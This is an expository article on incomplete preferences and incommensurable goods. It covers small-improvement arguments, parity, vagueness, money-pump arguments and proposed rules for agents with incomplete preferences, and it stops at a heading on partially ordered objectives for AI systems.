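Schmutzler (2025), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, distinguishes vertical from horizontal differences between products by what buyers would choose at equal prices, not by the products' attributes. He divides a product's value into an objective part, such as durability, and a subjective part, such as style. Suppose everyone values one television's greater durability at $100, but some people prefer the other's style. If nobody values the difference in style at more than $60, all buyers still prefer the durable set at equal prices,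 and the products differ vertically. If some buyers value it at $150, they prefer the stylish set, and the products differ horizontally.

Dominance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for people to agree on a ranking. They can also agree when the attributes conflict, as long as the difference they agree about is large enough. In these models, individuals still have definite preferences under horizontal differentiation. Each resident of the valley knows which shop she prefers, and the gap appears only in the ranking that the residents share. A researcher who pools many people's comparisons could easily mistake this disagreement for individual uncertainty.

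### Price as an attribute and price as a scale

The buyer holds price equal when she compares A with B, so she doesn't need to know what a dollar is worth to her. She can also use price as a common scale by converting every other attribute into dollars. The options then don't have to match on any attribute, because each has a single total and any two totals can be compared.

On a statistics blog, Phil Price gives an example of when a buyer might need such a scale. One phone is fast and long-lived but expensive, another is fast and cheap but short-lived, and a third is cheap and long-lived but slow. None dominates, and he argues that choosing the best one requires putting all three on a single scale of preference. The buyer could easily choose a phone that was fast, cheap and long-lived without such a scale. He then supposes that the shop raises that phone's price to match the expensive one,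 and asks whether the buyer has suddenly acquired a scale or already had one she hadn't thought about. A commenter replied that she only has to prefer one phone to each of the others, which doesn't require a number for every phone. That is logically correct, but it doesn't explain how she would form those preferences when the attributes conflict.

Money is the obvious candidate for a common scale, but a sum of money could measure either a thing's market price, which is the same for everyone, or its worth to a particular buyer. Market prices give a complete ranking of everything for sale, but only by cost. Television A and the holiday tie at $400, although the buyer does not regard them as equally good. If the price of a thing measured its worth to her, she could never gain by buying anything, because she would always give up exactly as much as she received. Market prices also omit whatever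 nobody sells, such as the company of friends.

Willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for something, is closer to a measure of her own valuation. In Schmutzler's model, each buyer has a willingness to pay for every product and chooses the product for which it exceeds the price by the most. If the buyer would pay up to $520 for A and $470 for the holiday, and both cost $400, she should take A, which leaves her $120 ahead instead of $70.

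This settles the choice only if she can name the figures. She may be sure that A is worth $520 to her but able to say only that the holiday is worth between $450 and $600. The holiday then leaves her between $50 and $200 ahead, and A's $120 lies inside that range. Taking $10 off the price of A raises its advantage to $130, which is still inside the range. Converting the options into money means she has to compare the holiday with a sum of money instead of a television, which she may find just as hard. If an interviewer insists on a single figure, she can give one, but the figure alone will not show whether she had it in mind before the interviewer asked.

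Even a precise figure describes one person at one time. Another commenter on Price's post distinguished willingness from ability to pay. He said he might be willing to pay a million dollars for a cancer treatment, but that would not help him if he didn't have the money. What the television buyer would pay also depends on how much money she has. After a pay rise, she might value a point of picture quality at $60 instead of $40 and switch from C to A, although her eyesight and her taste in films haven't changed. Using these figures to compare people is even riskier. If a rich man would pay $2,000 for the holiday and she would pay $500, it does not follow that he would enjoy it more or needs it more.

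Cost-benefit analysts convert the different effects of a policy into money and add them up, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often disagree about how to do this. Some people also reject the conversion itself, and it remains controversial whether environmental damage is comparable to a financial loss at all. Someone who refuses to put a price on a forest may still have thought about its value.

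### Two favourite books

Two things can share a category and a price and still be unranked. In *Ubiquitous Incommensurability*, David MacIver describes two of his favourite books. *Sorting Things Out* is a nonfiction work about classification systems, and *A Civil Campaign* is a romantic comedy from late in a space-opera series. He says that both improved his life and that there is no book he strictly prefers to either, but he doesn't think it makes sense to ask which he likes better, and which one he would choose depends on the question.

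| Situation | Book he favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He must give one away | *Sorting Things Out* | It would cost more to replace |
| He can have a spare copy of one | *A Civil Campaign* | He knows more people who would enjoy it as a gift |
| He can reread only one | *Sorting Things Out* | He uses its ideas more often |
| He is stuck on a desert island with one | *A Civil Campaign* | It is more comforting to reread |

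The first two answers depend partly on replacement costs and on his friends' tastes, so they are weak evidence about how much he likes each book. If the books cost the same, he would no longer have his reason for keeping *Sorting Things Out*, but he would still have difficulty comparing them. The last two answers concern only his own reading, and they still differ. Books have no single use, and a work of scholarship and a comedy are good for different things.

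A critic could reply that MacIver's preferences have no gap. He answers all four questions, so perhaps he ranks situations completely and merely leaves the situation out when he compares the books. One could then calculate which book he prefers overall from the probability of each situation and how much he cares about the difference in each. MacIver anticipates this demand and declines to meet it, which doesn't prove that the calculation is impossible. But the resulting ranking would depend on numbers he hasn't given, such as how likely he is to be stranded on an island.

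He can easily rank *The Tao of Pooh*, which he considers a dreadful book, below both favourites. Neither comparison requires dominance. He thinks *Sorting Things Out* is unambiguously better than *The Tao of Pooh*, even though *The Tao of Pooh* is probably more accessible. He can rank the two without an exact exchange rate between accessibility and everything else he values in a book, because no rate he would take seriously gives accessibility enough weight to change the result.

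## Philosophical arguments about ranking unlike goods

MacIver ranks a dreadful book below both of his favourites but cannot rank the two favourites. Philosophers have argued about such pairs since the 1970s, usually with options that differ more than two books do, such as careers in law and music. They disagree about why the ranking is missing. Perhaps neither career is at least as good as the other, perhaps one is better but nobody can tell which, or perhaps the word "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Most of these arguments concern which option is in fact better, so a person who knows her own preferences can still be wrong about the answer.

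### Comparing in some respect

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, agrees with Thomson that every comparison needs a covering consideration, so "better" relates two items and a respect in which we compare them. When several concerns matter and no single word combines them, Chang lets us invent a term. "Goodness as a career" can be a label for a list that includes salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family. The label keeps the list the same throughout an argument, so nobody mistakes a change in the list for a gap in the ranking.

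Sometimes the respect in which items are being compared does not apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing the number four with the colour blue for tastiness. They cannot be ranked because neither has a taste. Philosophers call this noncomparability. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, points out that it can also arise between things of the same kind. Mozart was not a sculptor, so we cannot compare him with other people for excellence as a sculptor. When a respect does not apply to an item, the item cannot be compared with anything in that respect. A holiday that a buyer cannot rank against a television, however, may still be clearly better than another holiday.

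Her four options contain both kinds of blank. The holiday's missing picture score is a case of noncomparability. The other kind appears when she compares the options as ways to spend $400. That standard applies to both the holiday and the televisions, but she still cannot rank them.

### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. L is the legal career, M is the musical career, and L+ is the same legal career with a slightly higher salary. The covering consideration is how good each option is as a career.

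1. L is neither better nor worse than M.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M.
4. Therefore L is not better than M, worse than M or equally good.

The reasoning is the same as with the ten-dollar discount on the television, except that the premises now describe the careers instead of the buyer's preferences.

Critics mostly accept that the higher salary makes L+ better than L. One objection is that the salary makes L+ better only *as a legal career*, so the covering consideration changes halfway through the argument. Chang replies that we could compare two legal careers instead, one in public-interest law and one in corporate law. A small raise for the public-interest lawyer would not necessarily make hers the better legal career.

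Most of the dispute is about premises 1 and 3, and about what follows from the conclusion. Raz infers that the two careers are incomparable. That inference also requires what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good.

### A hidden ranking

Someone who thinks a ranking always exists will say that at least one of premises 1 and 3 is false. For example, L may be somewhat worse than M, and the raise may be too small to close the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Forrester, who argued in 2022 that options can seem incommensurable only because we don't know enough about them. The missing knowledge might be hard or impossible to get.

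Chang answers with a choice between a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea. A drinker judges that neither tastes better to her. She also judges that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. She doesn't seem to be missing any fact, since the question is how the drinks taste to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she finished the tea, so Chang offers a second example, a choice between two dresses in plain view.

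This reply does not extend easily to careers, where people have no such authority. For those cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has read everything by two philosophers, Aye and Bea, and concludes after long discussion that neither has shown more talent. She takes this as positive evidence that neither is more talented. It is some evidence, but a careful committee could also reach that conclusion if one candidate were slightly better in a way nobody could detect.

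Her most general argument does not rely on a judgment about any particular pair. She considers two very different careers, X and Y, and varies the salary of X. X is better than Y if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. She assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, there must be a version of X, X*, that is neither better nor worse than Y. If X* and Y were equally good, adding fifty cents to X* would make it better than Y, and subtracting fifty cents would make it worse. But those two versions differ by only a dollar, so X* and Y cannot be equally good either.

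A defender of hidden rankings has to reject the supposition about the dollar and say that at some exact salary, which nobody could identify, one more dollar turns a worse career into a better one. This is hard to believe, but a complete ranking implies it if every cent makes a career a little better.

### The logic of "better"

In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue for completeness from the way people use comparative words. Under their principle, Comparability, if F is any natural-language word with a comparative, such as "tall" or "good", then of any two things, one is at least as F as the other, provided that each is at least as F as itself. The proviso excludes cases where the word does not apply, such as "tasty" applied to the number four. If the principle is correct, Raz's premises cannot all be true, whatever we learn about law and music.

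They argue that Comparability explains why several patterns of inference seem obviously valid. They make a similar case for transitivity with an invented word, "glof", borrowed from an earlier author. If John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. Transitivity therefore seems to belong to the logic of comparatives. The parallel case for Comparability is less obvious. It would be surprising to hear that neither John nor Mary is at least as glof as the other, but many people would not hear it as a contradiction.

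Some of their other arguments use a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. This creates a difficulty for Raz if the extra salary is just enough to make the legal career good, so that L+ is good and L is not. If the musical career is good, it is better than L, which contradicts premise 1. If it is not good, L+ is better than it, which contradicts premise 3. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) respond to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility of incomparable values. A defender of Raz's premises could reject the principle or say that it is indeterminate whether the musical career is good.

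In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues take Comparability for granted and derive its consequences for preference, belief and choice. They acknowledge that readers who find those consequences unacceptable may treat them as further reasons to reject the principle. The linguistic argument also would not change the buyer's behaviour, because even if one of her options must be at least as good as the other, she still cannot say which.

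### Vagueness

John Broome and others think that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. On this view, premises 1 and 3 are neither true nor false. One of the three standard relations holds between L and M, but it is indeterminate which. For example, several ways of weighing salary against interesting work might be acceptable, with L better than M on some of them and worse on others, and L+ better than L on all of them. The buyer's rough rate of $40 to $60 for a point of picture quality could be indeterminate in the same way, if no exact rate within the range is the right one.

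Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle:

If it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true that x is more F than y.

A line of legal careers might differ only in salary, with those in a middle band neither better nor worse than M nor equally good. The lower edge of this band is presumably vague, so just below it there would be careers that are definitely not better than M, but for which it is indeterminate whether M is better. The collapsing principle implies that M is better than these careers, so they are not borderline after all, and the band would need a sharp edge. Broome finds a sharp edge implausible and concludes that there is no such band, only a range of careers for which it is indeterminate whether the career or M is better.

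We can build a counterexample to the collapsing principle from Chang's suggestion that it may be vague whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity. Consider two composers who are alike except that only one was famous while alive. It is false that the obscure composer was more creative, and it is indeterminate whether the famous one was. The collapsing principle then implies that the famous composer was definitely more creative, which seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many published counterexamples weaken Broome's argument, although some philosophers defend the principle or versions of it. The vagueness view can still be right if the principle is false. We already accept that words have borderline cases, and if these explain the hard comparisons, there is less need for incommensurability or for a new relation.

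Chang's main reply concerns how we would settle a hard case if we had to. Suppose Jack and Jill must each sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile, and nothing depends on the result. Either could toss a coin, and if they chose different piles they would have nothing to argue about. If they disagreed about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they could give reasons, and a coin toss would not settle the question. The same holds for whether keeping a promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness.

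A defender of vagueness can say that Jack and Jill are choosing between acceptable weightings, just as they might choose between precise definitions of "bald". Chang answers that people also give reasons for their weightings, for example when they argue about whether originality matters more to philosophical talent than clarity. This shows that creativity differs from baldness, but creativity could still be vague in a less familiar way that lets people argue about borderline cases. Chang allows for that possibility and asks its defenders to explain it.

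### Mozart, Michelangelo and a very bad sculptor

Chang agrees with Raz that none of the three standard relations holds in some hard cases, but she denies that this makes the items incomparable, since they may be on a par. She counts items as incomparable only if no positive value relation holds between them. "Better than" is positive because it describes how two things are related, while "neither better nor worse than" describes only how they are not related. This leaves open whether better, worse and equal are the only positive relations.

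Chang compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity, assuming that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. She argues that a difference in kind is not enough to make two things incomparable, because Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. In general, Chang says, we can almost always compare an outstanding ("notable") item of one kind with a poor ("nominal") item of another. For example, a wonderful holiday is better than a television that barely works.

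The chaining argument starts from this clear case and uses a series of sculptors running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect of creativity. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If he is also neither better than, worse than, nor equal to Michelangelo, a fourth relation must hold between them.

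Chang recognises exceptions to the principle about small changes. Suppose we rank two states of affairs only when at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. If the first number is your well-being and the second is mine, this rule does not rank (10, 9) against (9, 10). Raising your well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change in one respect has made the states comparable. Similarly, a buyer who ranked televisions only by dominance could not compare A at $301 with C at $300, but taking one dollar off A would make it dominate C. Chang therefore limits her principle to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another.

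In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Boot (2008) argues that the principle fails even with this limit. He compares a career that scores 5 for salary and 10 for working environment with a series of careers that all score 5 for environment but have increasingly high salary scores.

| Salary score | How it compares with the career scoring 5 and 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | lower salary, worse environment |
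| 5 | equal salary, worse environment |
| 6 | slightly higher salary, worse environment |
| 10 | much higher salary, worse environment |

At first the poorly paid career is plainly worse, and nobody has to weigh salary against environment. Once its salary score passes 5, the comparison requires a trade-off. The original question was whether such a trade-off is possible, so Boot thinks the easy comparison doesn't help answer it.

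Chang could start the chain at a salary of 6, where there is already something to balance. Boot replies that if the salary advantage is trivial, we ignore it and still balance nothing. If it is significant, Boot argues, calling the better-paid career worse already assumes that the two respects can be balanced. This seems too strict, because most people would reject a job with a modest raise and a miserable office even if they could not say exactly how much pay would make up for the office. MacIver similarly ranks a dreadful but accessible book below an excellent one. Boot considers a reply like this and argues that further raises still cause a relevant change, because reasons that once determined the choice no longer do.

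In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) compares the chaining argument with a sorites, a fallacy that reaches a false conclusion through many small, seemingly harmless steps. For example, if someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, it would follow that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Each step seems safe because "rich" has no sharp boundary, and "comparable with Mozart" may not have one either. Talentlessi could be clearly comparable with Mozart and Michelangelo clearly incomparable, with some of the sculptors between them borderline.

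Chang suggested that comparability might not be vague, because it does not seem to come in degrees, though she was not sure this was decisive. Her arguments about coin tosses concern whether Michelangelo is a borderline case of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson points out that Michelangelo might not be a borderline case of any of these and might lie well inside a zone of incomparability with vague edges. According to Elson, if "comparable" is vague, the chaining argument is most plausibly a sorites. If it is precise, the argument either assumes what it should prove or will not persuade an opponent, who can say that comparability stops at a definite point in the chain.

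Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, also finds the chaining argument too similar to a sorites to be convincing, although he thinks that parity is possible. Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* questions the same step in Chang's argument and concludes that, if these doubts are justified, her argument for a fourth relation fails. Elson's objection seems especially damaging because it does not depend on how the respects are balanced. The comparison with Talentlessi still shows that very different things can be comparable, but we cannot infer from it that Michelangelo is comparable too.

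### Parfit's imprecise equality

Derek Parfit used a small improvement to reach a conclusion close to Chang's. In his example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. The Second Poet still need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit first called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal" and later "imprecisely" equal. He thought that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts, and he did not mean that the difference between them is small or that our words are vague.

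Chang reads Parfit as keeping the three standard comparisons (better, worse and equal) but allowing each to be precise or rough, whereas she adds a fourth, parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Parfit's idea as too elusive to say exactly how it differs from parity. On both views, two items can be comparable even if a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other.

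### Preferences that reason permits

Joshua Gert proposed explaining parity through the preferences it is rational to have, and Rabinowicz developed the idea into a model. He assumes that people know the options well. Then x is better than y if everyone is rationally required to prefer x, and the two are equally good if everyone is rationally required to be indifferent. They are on a par if preferring x and preferring y are both rationally permissible. They are incomparable if neither preference is permissible and indifference isn't either.

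Rabinowicz defines one option as better than another exactly when every ordering in K, the set of all permissible preference orderings, ranks it higher. Each ordering covers all the options but may leave some pairs unranked. A set of utilities can represent one buyer's partial order in much the same way, but the orderings in K may belong to different people, none of whom need be mistaken. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations – Old Wine in New Barrels*, connects this to options with several attributes. If two ways of weighing the attributes are equally justified and favour different options, a person may reasonably adopt either.

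The model also allows more relations than Chang proposed. When a person considers x and y, she may prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent or have no preference. Each of these four attitudes may or may not be rationally permissible, but at least one must be, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Parity covers the four relations in which both preferences are permissible, since indifference and the lack of a preference may each be permissible or not.

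Gert had instead given each option its own range of permissible strengths of preference. One option was better than another only if its whole range lay above the other's. Rabinowicz uses a choice between a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa to show why this fails. In his example, adding $100 to either trip improves that trip but doesn't make it better than the other one.

If Australia's range reaches at least as high as South Africa's, then "Australia plus $100", which lies wholly above Australia's range, also lies wholly above South Africa's and must be better than South Africa. If South Africa's range reaches higher, then "South Africa plus $100" must be better than Australia. Either result contradicts the supposition. Two complete orderings can represent the case, one with both versions of the Australian trip on top and the other with both versions of the South African trip on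 top. Both orderings place each trip with the bonus just above the same trip without it.

This account explains parity without a chain of sculptors, but it takes the permissible preferences as given, so it cannot settle disagreements about which preferences are permissible. Rabinowicz claims only that parity is conceptually possible. He is less sure that incomparability in his strict sense ever occurs between things to which the covering consideration applies. A possible example is a parent who must choose which of two children to save, where preferring either child seems as wrong as being indifferent.

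### Friendship and money

Another reason not to rank some goods, given by Raz and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is that refusing to compare them can be part of valuing them. Raz holds that someone who thinks a friendship can be worth more or less than a sum of money does not understand friendship and cannot be a true friend. Anderson argues that we should take different attitudes toward different goods. We use and exchange commodities, but we owe friends loyalty and concern, so ranking a friend against cash treats the friend as a commodity.

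Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, replies that these cases are better understood as "emphatic" comparisons between higher and lower goods. We think a man who abandons a friend for $500 has chosen badly, but we do not think the same of someone who gives up $500 to keep a friend. The obvious explanation is that the friendship is better than the money, and the difference would be hard to explain if the two were incomparable.

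A person can also refuse to sell something and still rank it against money. Someone who places every friendship above every sum of money has no gap in her ranking, even if she finds it insulting to be asked. Raz and Anderson can respond that she did not reach her refusal by calculating that friendship is worth more, and that her loyalty rules out the calculation. That may describe how a good friend thinks, but a comparison can have an answer even if loyalty forbids making it.

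This view hardly applies to a choice between a television and an ordinary holiday, because both are already for sale. It could apply if the buyer had promised to take the holiday with a friend, since she might then refuse to consider what the television was worth.

### The television and the holiday

Suppose the covering consideration is how well the buyer would spend her $400, and a ten-dollar discount on television A does not settle her choice. The views differ on how to describe her situation.

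| View | Relation between television A and the holiday | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | neither better, worse nor equally good, and no other positive relation | a large enough change in the options |
| Parity | comparable through a fourth relation | a large enough change in the options |
| Imprecise equality | equal, but not precisely | a large enough change in the options |
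| Vagueness | indeterminate which standard relation holds | a more precise standard of "better" |
| Ignorance | better, worse or equally good, but she does not know which | more knowledge |
| Complete comparatives | one is at least as good as the other | more knowledge, or a more precise standard if the case is vague |
| Permissible preferences | on a par if she could reasonably prefer either | nothing has to, since either preference is permissible |

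Her answer to the discount fits every row, so the small-improvement test cannot distinguish between them. Asking what would change her mind may help more. If reading about the hotel lets her decide, she probably lacked information. If she knows both options well and still cannot decide, ignorance is a less likely explanation, though someone who believes in a hidden ranking can always suppose that the missing fact is harder to find.

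In each case, a partial order of the buyer's preferences leaves the options unranked. Chang objects that partial orderings therefore underdescribe the attitudes a rational person can have, since they do not separate parity from incomparability. But on all of these views, leaving the options unranked accurately records which comparisons the buyer makes. The views differ about whether anyone should try to rank the options, and about whether a second buyer who confidently picks the holiday has found an answer that the first buyer missed or has a different and equally reasonable preference.

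## Choosing without a complete ranking

The television buyer has no best option, but she still has to spend her $400 on something. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards she could use. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who insists on an optimal option cannot justify choosing between two things she cannot rank, while someone who accepts a maximal one can justify choosing either. The buyer's maximal options are A, C and H.

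A finite partial order always has a maximal option. The buyer can find one by starting with any option and moving to another whenever she ranks it above her current one. Each move goes up, so by transitivity she never returns to an option she has left, and she eventually runs out of moves. An infinite list may have no maximal option, as when she can name any sum of money. If an optimal option exists, the maximal and optimal options are the same, because any maximal option must tie with the optimal one.

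Chang accepts neither standard. She thinks a choice is justified only if the chosen option is better than the alternatives, equal to them or on a par with them. The buyer could then justify choosing A over H if the two are on a par, but not if they are incomparable in Chang's strict sense. Under Sen's maximal standard, the buyer can choose without knowing which is the case. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) similarly concludes that the small-improvement argument and its variants need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

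### Swapping down

Suppose she owns television A, and a shop offers to exchange it for the holiday. Neither is better, so she may accept. The shop then offers to exchange the holiday for television B, and she may accept that too. She now owns B, which costs the same as A but has a worse picture. If the better picture is worth more than $10 to her, she should be willing to pay $10 to get A back. She would then own the television she started with and have $10 less, and the shop could repeat the trades.

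The stamp collector with cyclic preferences lost money because she preferred each new stamp to the last. The buyer, however, has no preference in her first two exchanges, so she could refuse either. A shop that tried this scheme might end up just swapping a holiday for a television, which would not necessarily make it money.

### The money pump for completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to turn this possible loss into one that the buyer cannot rationally avoid. He assumes that she knows every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than she does would not show that she is irrational.

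With that knowledge, she can avoid a simple trap. She owns A, can swap it for the holiday, and can then swap the holiday for A minus $10. If she makes the first swap, she might end up paying $10 for a television she already had, and she cannot end up with anything she prefers to A. Gustafsson argues that she must therefore refuse the first swap as a precaution. He then designs a sequence of offers in which taking this precaution leads to a loss. In the buyer's version, she starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the sequence.

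| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, minus $10 | she goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A, minus $20 | she goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | the holiday | she goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | the holiday, minus $10 | she keeps A for free |

Suppose these fees are too small to help her rank the television against the holiday, and she reasons backwards from the end. At offer 4 she might take either option, since she cannot rank them. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the holiday minus $10, which is worse than the holiday she can have now, and could not leave her with anything better than that holiday. So she would accept offer 3 as a precaution.

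At offer 2, then, she is really choosing between A minus $20 and the holiday, and she might take either. Refusing offer 1 could leave her with A minus $20, which is worse than A minus $10, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to A minus $10. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $10 to keep a television she could have kept for free.

The argument depends on several premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
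- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point, not on earlier offers. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- If a person's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice.
- Whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the person will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what she expects to choose.
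- If a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it also survives a slight worsening of the other.
- At any point she can reach without an irrational choice, she remains rational and trusts herself to remain so.
- If some preferences would force a person into irrationality in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

These premises also support precaution. Swapping A for the holiday and then the holiday for A minus $10 is an irrational sequence, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The later swap cannot be irrational, because by then A is gone and she is choosing between two things she cannot rank. So the earlier swap must be irrational, even if she would have kept the holiday.

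Under the last premise, it doesn't matter that no shop is likely to make these offers. The premise is also a demanding standard. Someone could admit that her preferences might cost her $10 in a contrived case and still see no reason to invent a ranking of televisions and holidays.

### Repudiation and commitment

John Broome would reply that when a person chooses the holiday over A in the first swap, she also chooses it over anything worse than A, including B. So when the shop later offers B, she should keep the holiday. She may change her mind, but then she has to repudiate her earlier choice. She might then end up worse off than she could have been, but Broome does not think this makes her irrational. She would be in what he calls a "puzzling condition" only if she endorsed both decisions at the same time.

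This explains what is odd about the two swaps but does little to protect her. If she sincerely repudiates her previous choice every time the shop makes an offer, she can keep losing money without being irrational by Broome's standard.

Nien-hê Hsieh argues that the reasons for choosing an option can also be reasons to stick with it. A career usually succeeds only if a person stays in it, and someone who keeps switching between law and music has not really chosen either. Someone who commits to music may also come to care more about what it provides, so that a later offer from a law firm no longer leaves her undecided. In Chang's related view, a person choosing between options on a par can create a new reason for her choice by committing to it.

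These replies are more convincing for choosing a career than for buying a television. Broome himself doubts that deciding always creates value, and it is hard to see why a holiday would become much better because the buyer had picked it. Gustafsson also objects that if a person has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, the original preferences still look irrational. But Hsieh's musician changes her preferences because she has spent years playing music, not to avoid exploitation.

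### Remembering what one has turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He rejects their assumption about how an agent with incomplete preferences may choose. Such an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. A buyer who follows this rule can swap A for the holiday but cannot then accept B, because B is worse than the A they gave up.

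The rule also solves the problem posed by the sequence of four offers. If she has refused the holiday at offer 3, she cannot take the holiday minus $10 at offer 4, so she would keep A. If she has refused A minus $10 at offer 1, she cannot take A minus $20 at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads either to A for free or to the holiday. Neither is worse than A minus $10, so she can safely refuse offer 1.

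Petersen (2023) develops a formal rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The rule is meant to make an agent opportunistic, which Petersen defines as never accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain.

The drawback is that the agent must remember its earlier choices and let them affect its later ones. Two buyers with the same preferences might have to choose differently between the same two options because one of them refused something an hour ago. This violates decision-tree separability, a premise that *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticizes for treating agents as memoryless. This criticism is slightly unfair to Gustafsson, whose agents may remember everything, since he denies only that the past should affect which choices are rational.

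Gustafsson objects that the holiday without the fee is no longer available at offer 4. The buyer has no preference between A and the holiday minus $10, so he cannot see what would be irrational about taking the holiday. He regards the refused offer as a sunk cost. But the buyer can keep her incomplete preferences and still avoid the loss if following her rule is permissible, even if breaking it would not be irrational. Gustafsson concedes that the argument fails if rationality requires sticking to a plan whenever one does not prefer to abandon it, but he denies that rationality requires this.

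The rule should also be limited to preventing losses she could have foreseen. Suppose she gave up A for the holiday, the hotel then burned down, and the shop had only B left. It would be silly to refuse B because she once owned A.

### Sweetened prizes

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a single-choice problem for incomplete preferences. In a version with the buyer's options, she must choose between two tickets before a fair coin toss.

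| Coin | Ticket X | Ticket Y |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A plus $10 | the holiday |
| Tails | the holiday plus $10 | A |

Hare argues that she should take ticket X. Tickets X and Y each give her an even chance of the television or the holiday, but X also adds $10 whichever prize she wins. The two utility functions that represent her partial order both rank X higher. The first gives the television a score of 4 and the holiday 1, and the second gives them 2 and 4. If $10 adds 0.1 to every score, X averages 2.6 and Y 2.5 on the first function, and X averages 3.1 and Y 3 on the second.

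One can argue against preferring X by considering each result of the coin separately. If it lands heads, X gives her A plus $10 and Y gives her the holiday, and she cannot rank the two. If it lands tails, X gives her the holiday plus $10 and Y gives her A, and she cannot rank those either. She therefore knows that once she sees how the coin landed, she will not prefer what X gives her, so it is hard to explain why she should prefer X now.

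The scores suggest choosing X, because its possible gain is larger than its possible loss on both functions. On the first, X is better by 3.1 if the coin lands heads and worse by 2.9 if it lands tails. On the second, it is worse by 1.9 on heads and better by 2.1 on tails. Neither function alone represents her preferences, however. An opponent of Hare can reply that this argument treats each function as a set of tastes she might have, when she may have no settled preference between the prizes. The encyclopedia reports little consensus.

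*Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) refines Hare's criterion by considering all the coherent ways of completing a person's ranking. Kaivanto argues that the refined criterion is immune to a weaker money pump proposed by Martin Peterson. It would therefore let the buyer take the extra $10 without deciding whether she prefers televisions to holidays.

### Whether agents gain by completing their preferences

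A cautious buyer might trade only when she prefers the new option. She would never move from A through the holiday to B, but she would miss some gains. Suppose the shop offers to swap A for the holiday and then the holiday for A plus $10. She refuses the first swap, so she never reaches the second, although the two together would have left her $10 richer.

In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell describe an agent of this kind as a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. They argue that the members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose the buyer has an even chance of receiving A or the holiday, and the shop will then offer to swap it for the other one plus $10. If the members keep their vetoes, she refuses the swap. If she commits beforehand to accept, she in effect moves from ticket Y to ticket X, which is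 better on both utility functions. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent that takes every such gain will act as if it is maximizing a single utility function.

Thornley replied that they had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he called a "myopic veto rule". He agrees that this rule can make an agent miss sure gains. But a buyer who looks ahead can swap A for the holiday because she knows she can get A plus $10 next. She can also plan to accept the shop's offer after the coin toss. Neither plan requires her to rank televisions and holidays in general.

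A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's rule merely moves the completion to the start. The agent picks a plan when it is turned on, then acts as though its preferences were complete. This is a drawback if the agent's designers wanted it to stay open to both options. But an agent can act consistently with a complete ranking without having that ranking. The buyer could have picked a different plan at the start without going against any of her preferences, and she may pick a different one next time. Someone who saw only her later trades could easily mistake her plan for a preference.

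### Partially ordered objectives for AI systems

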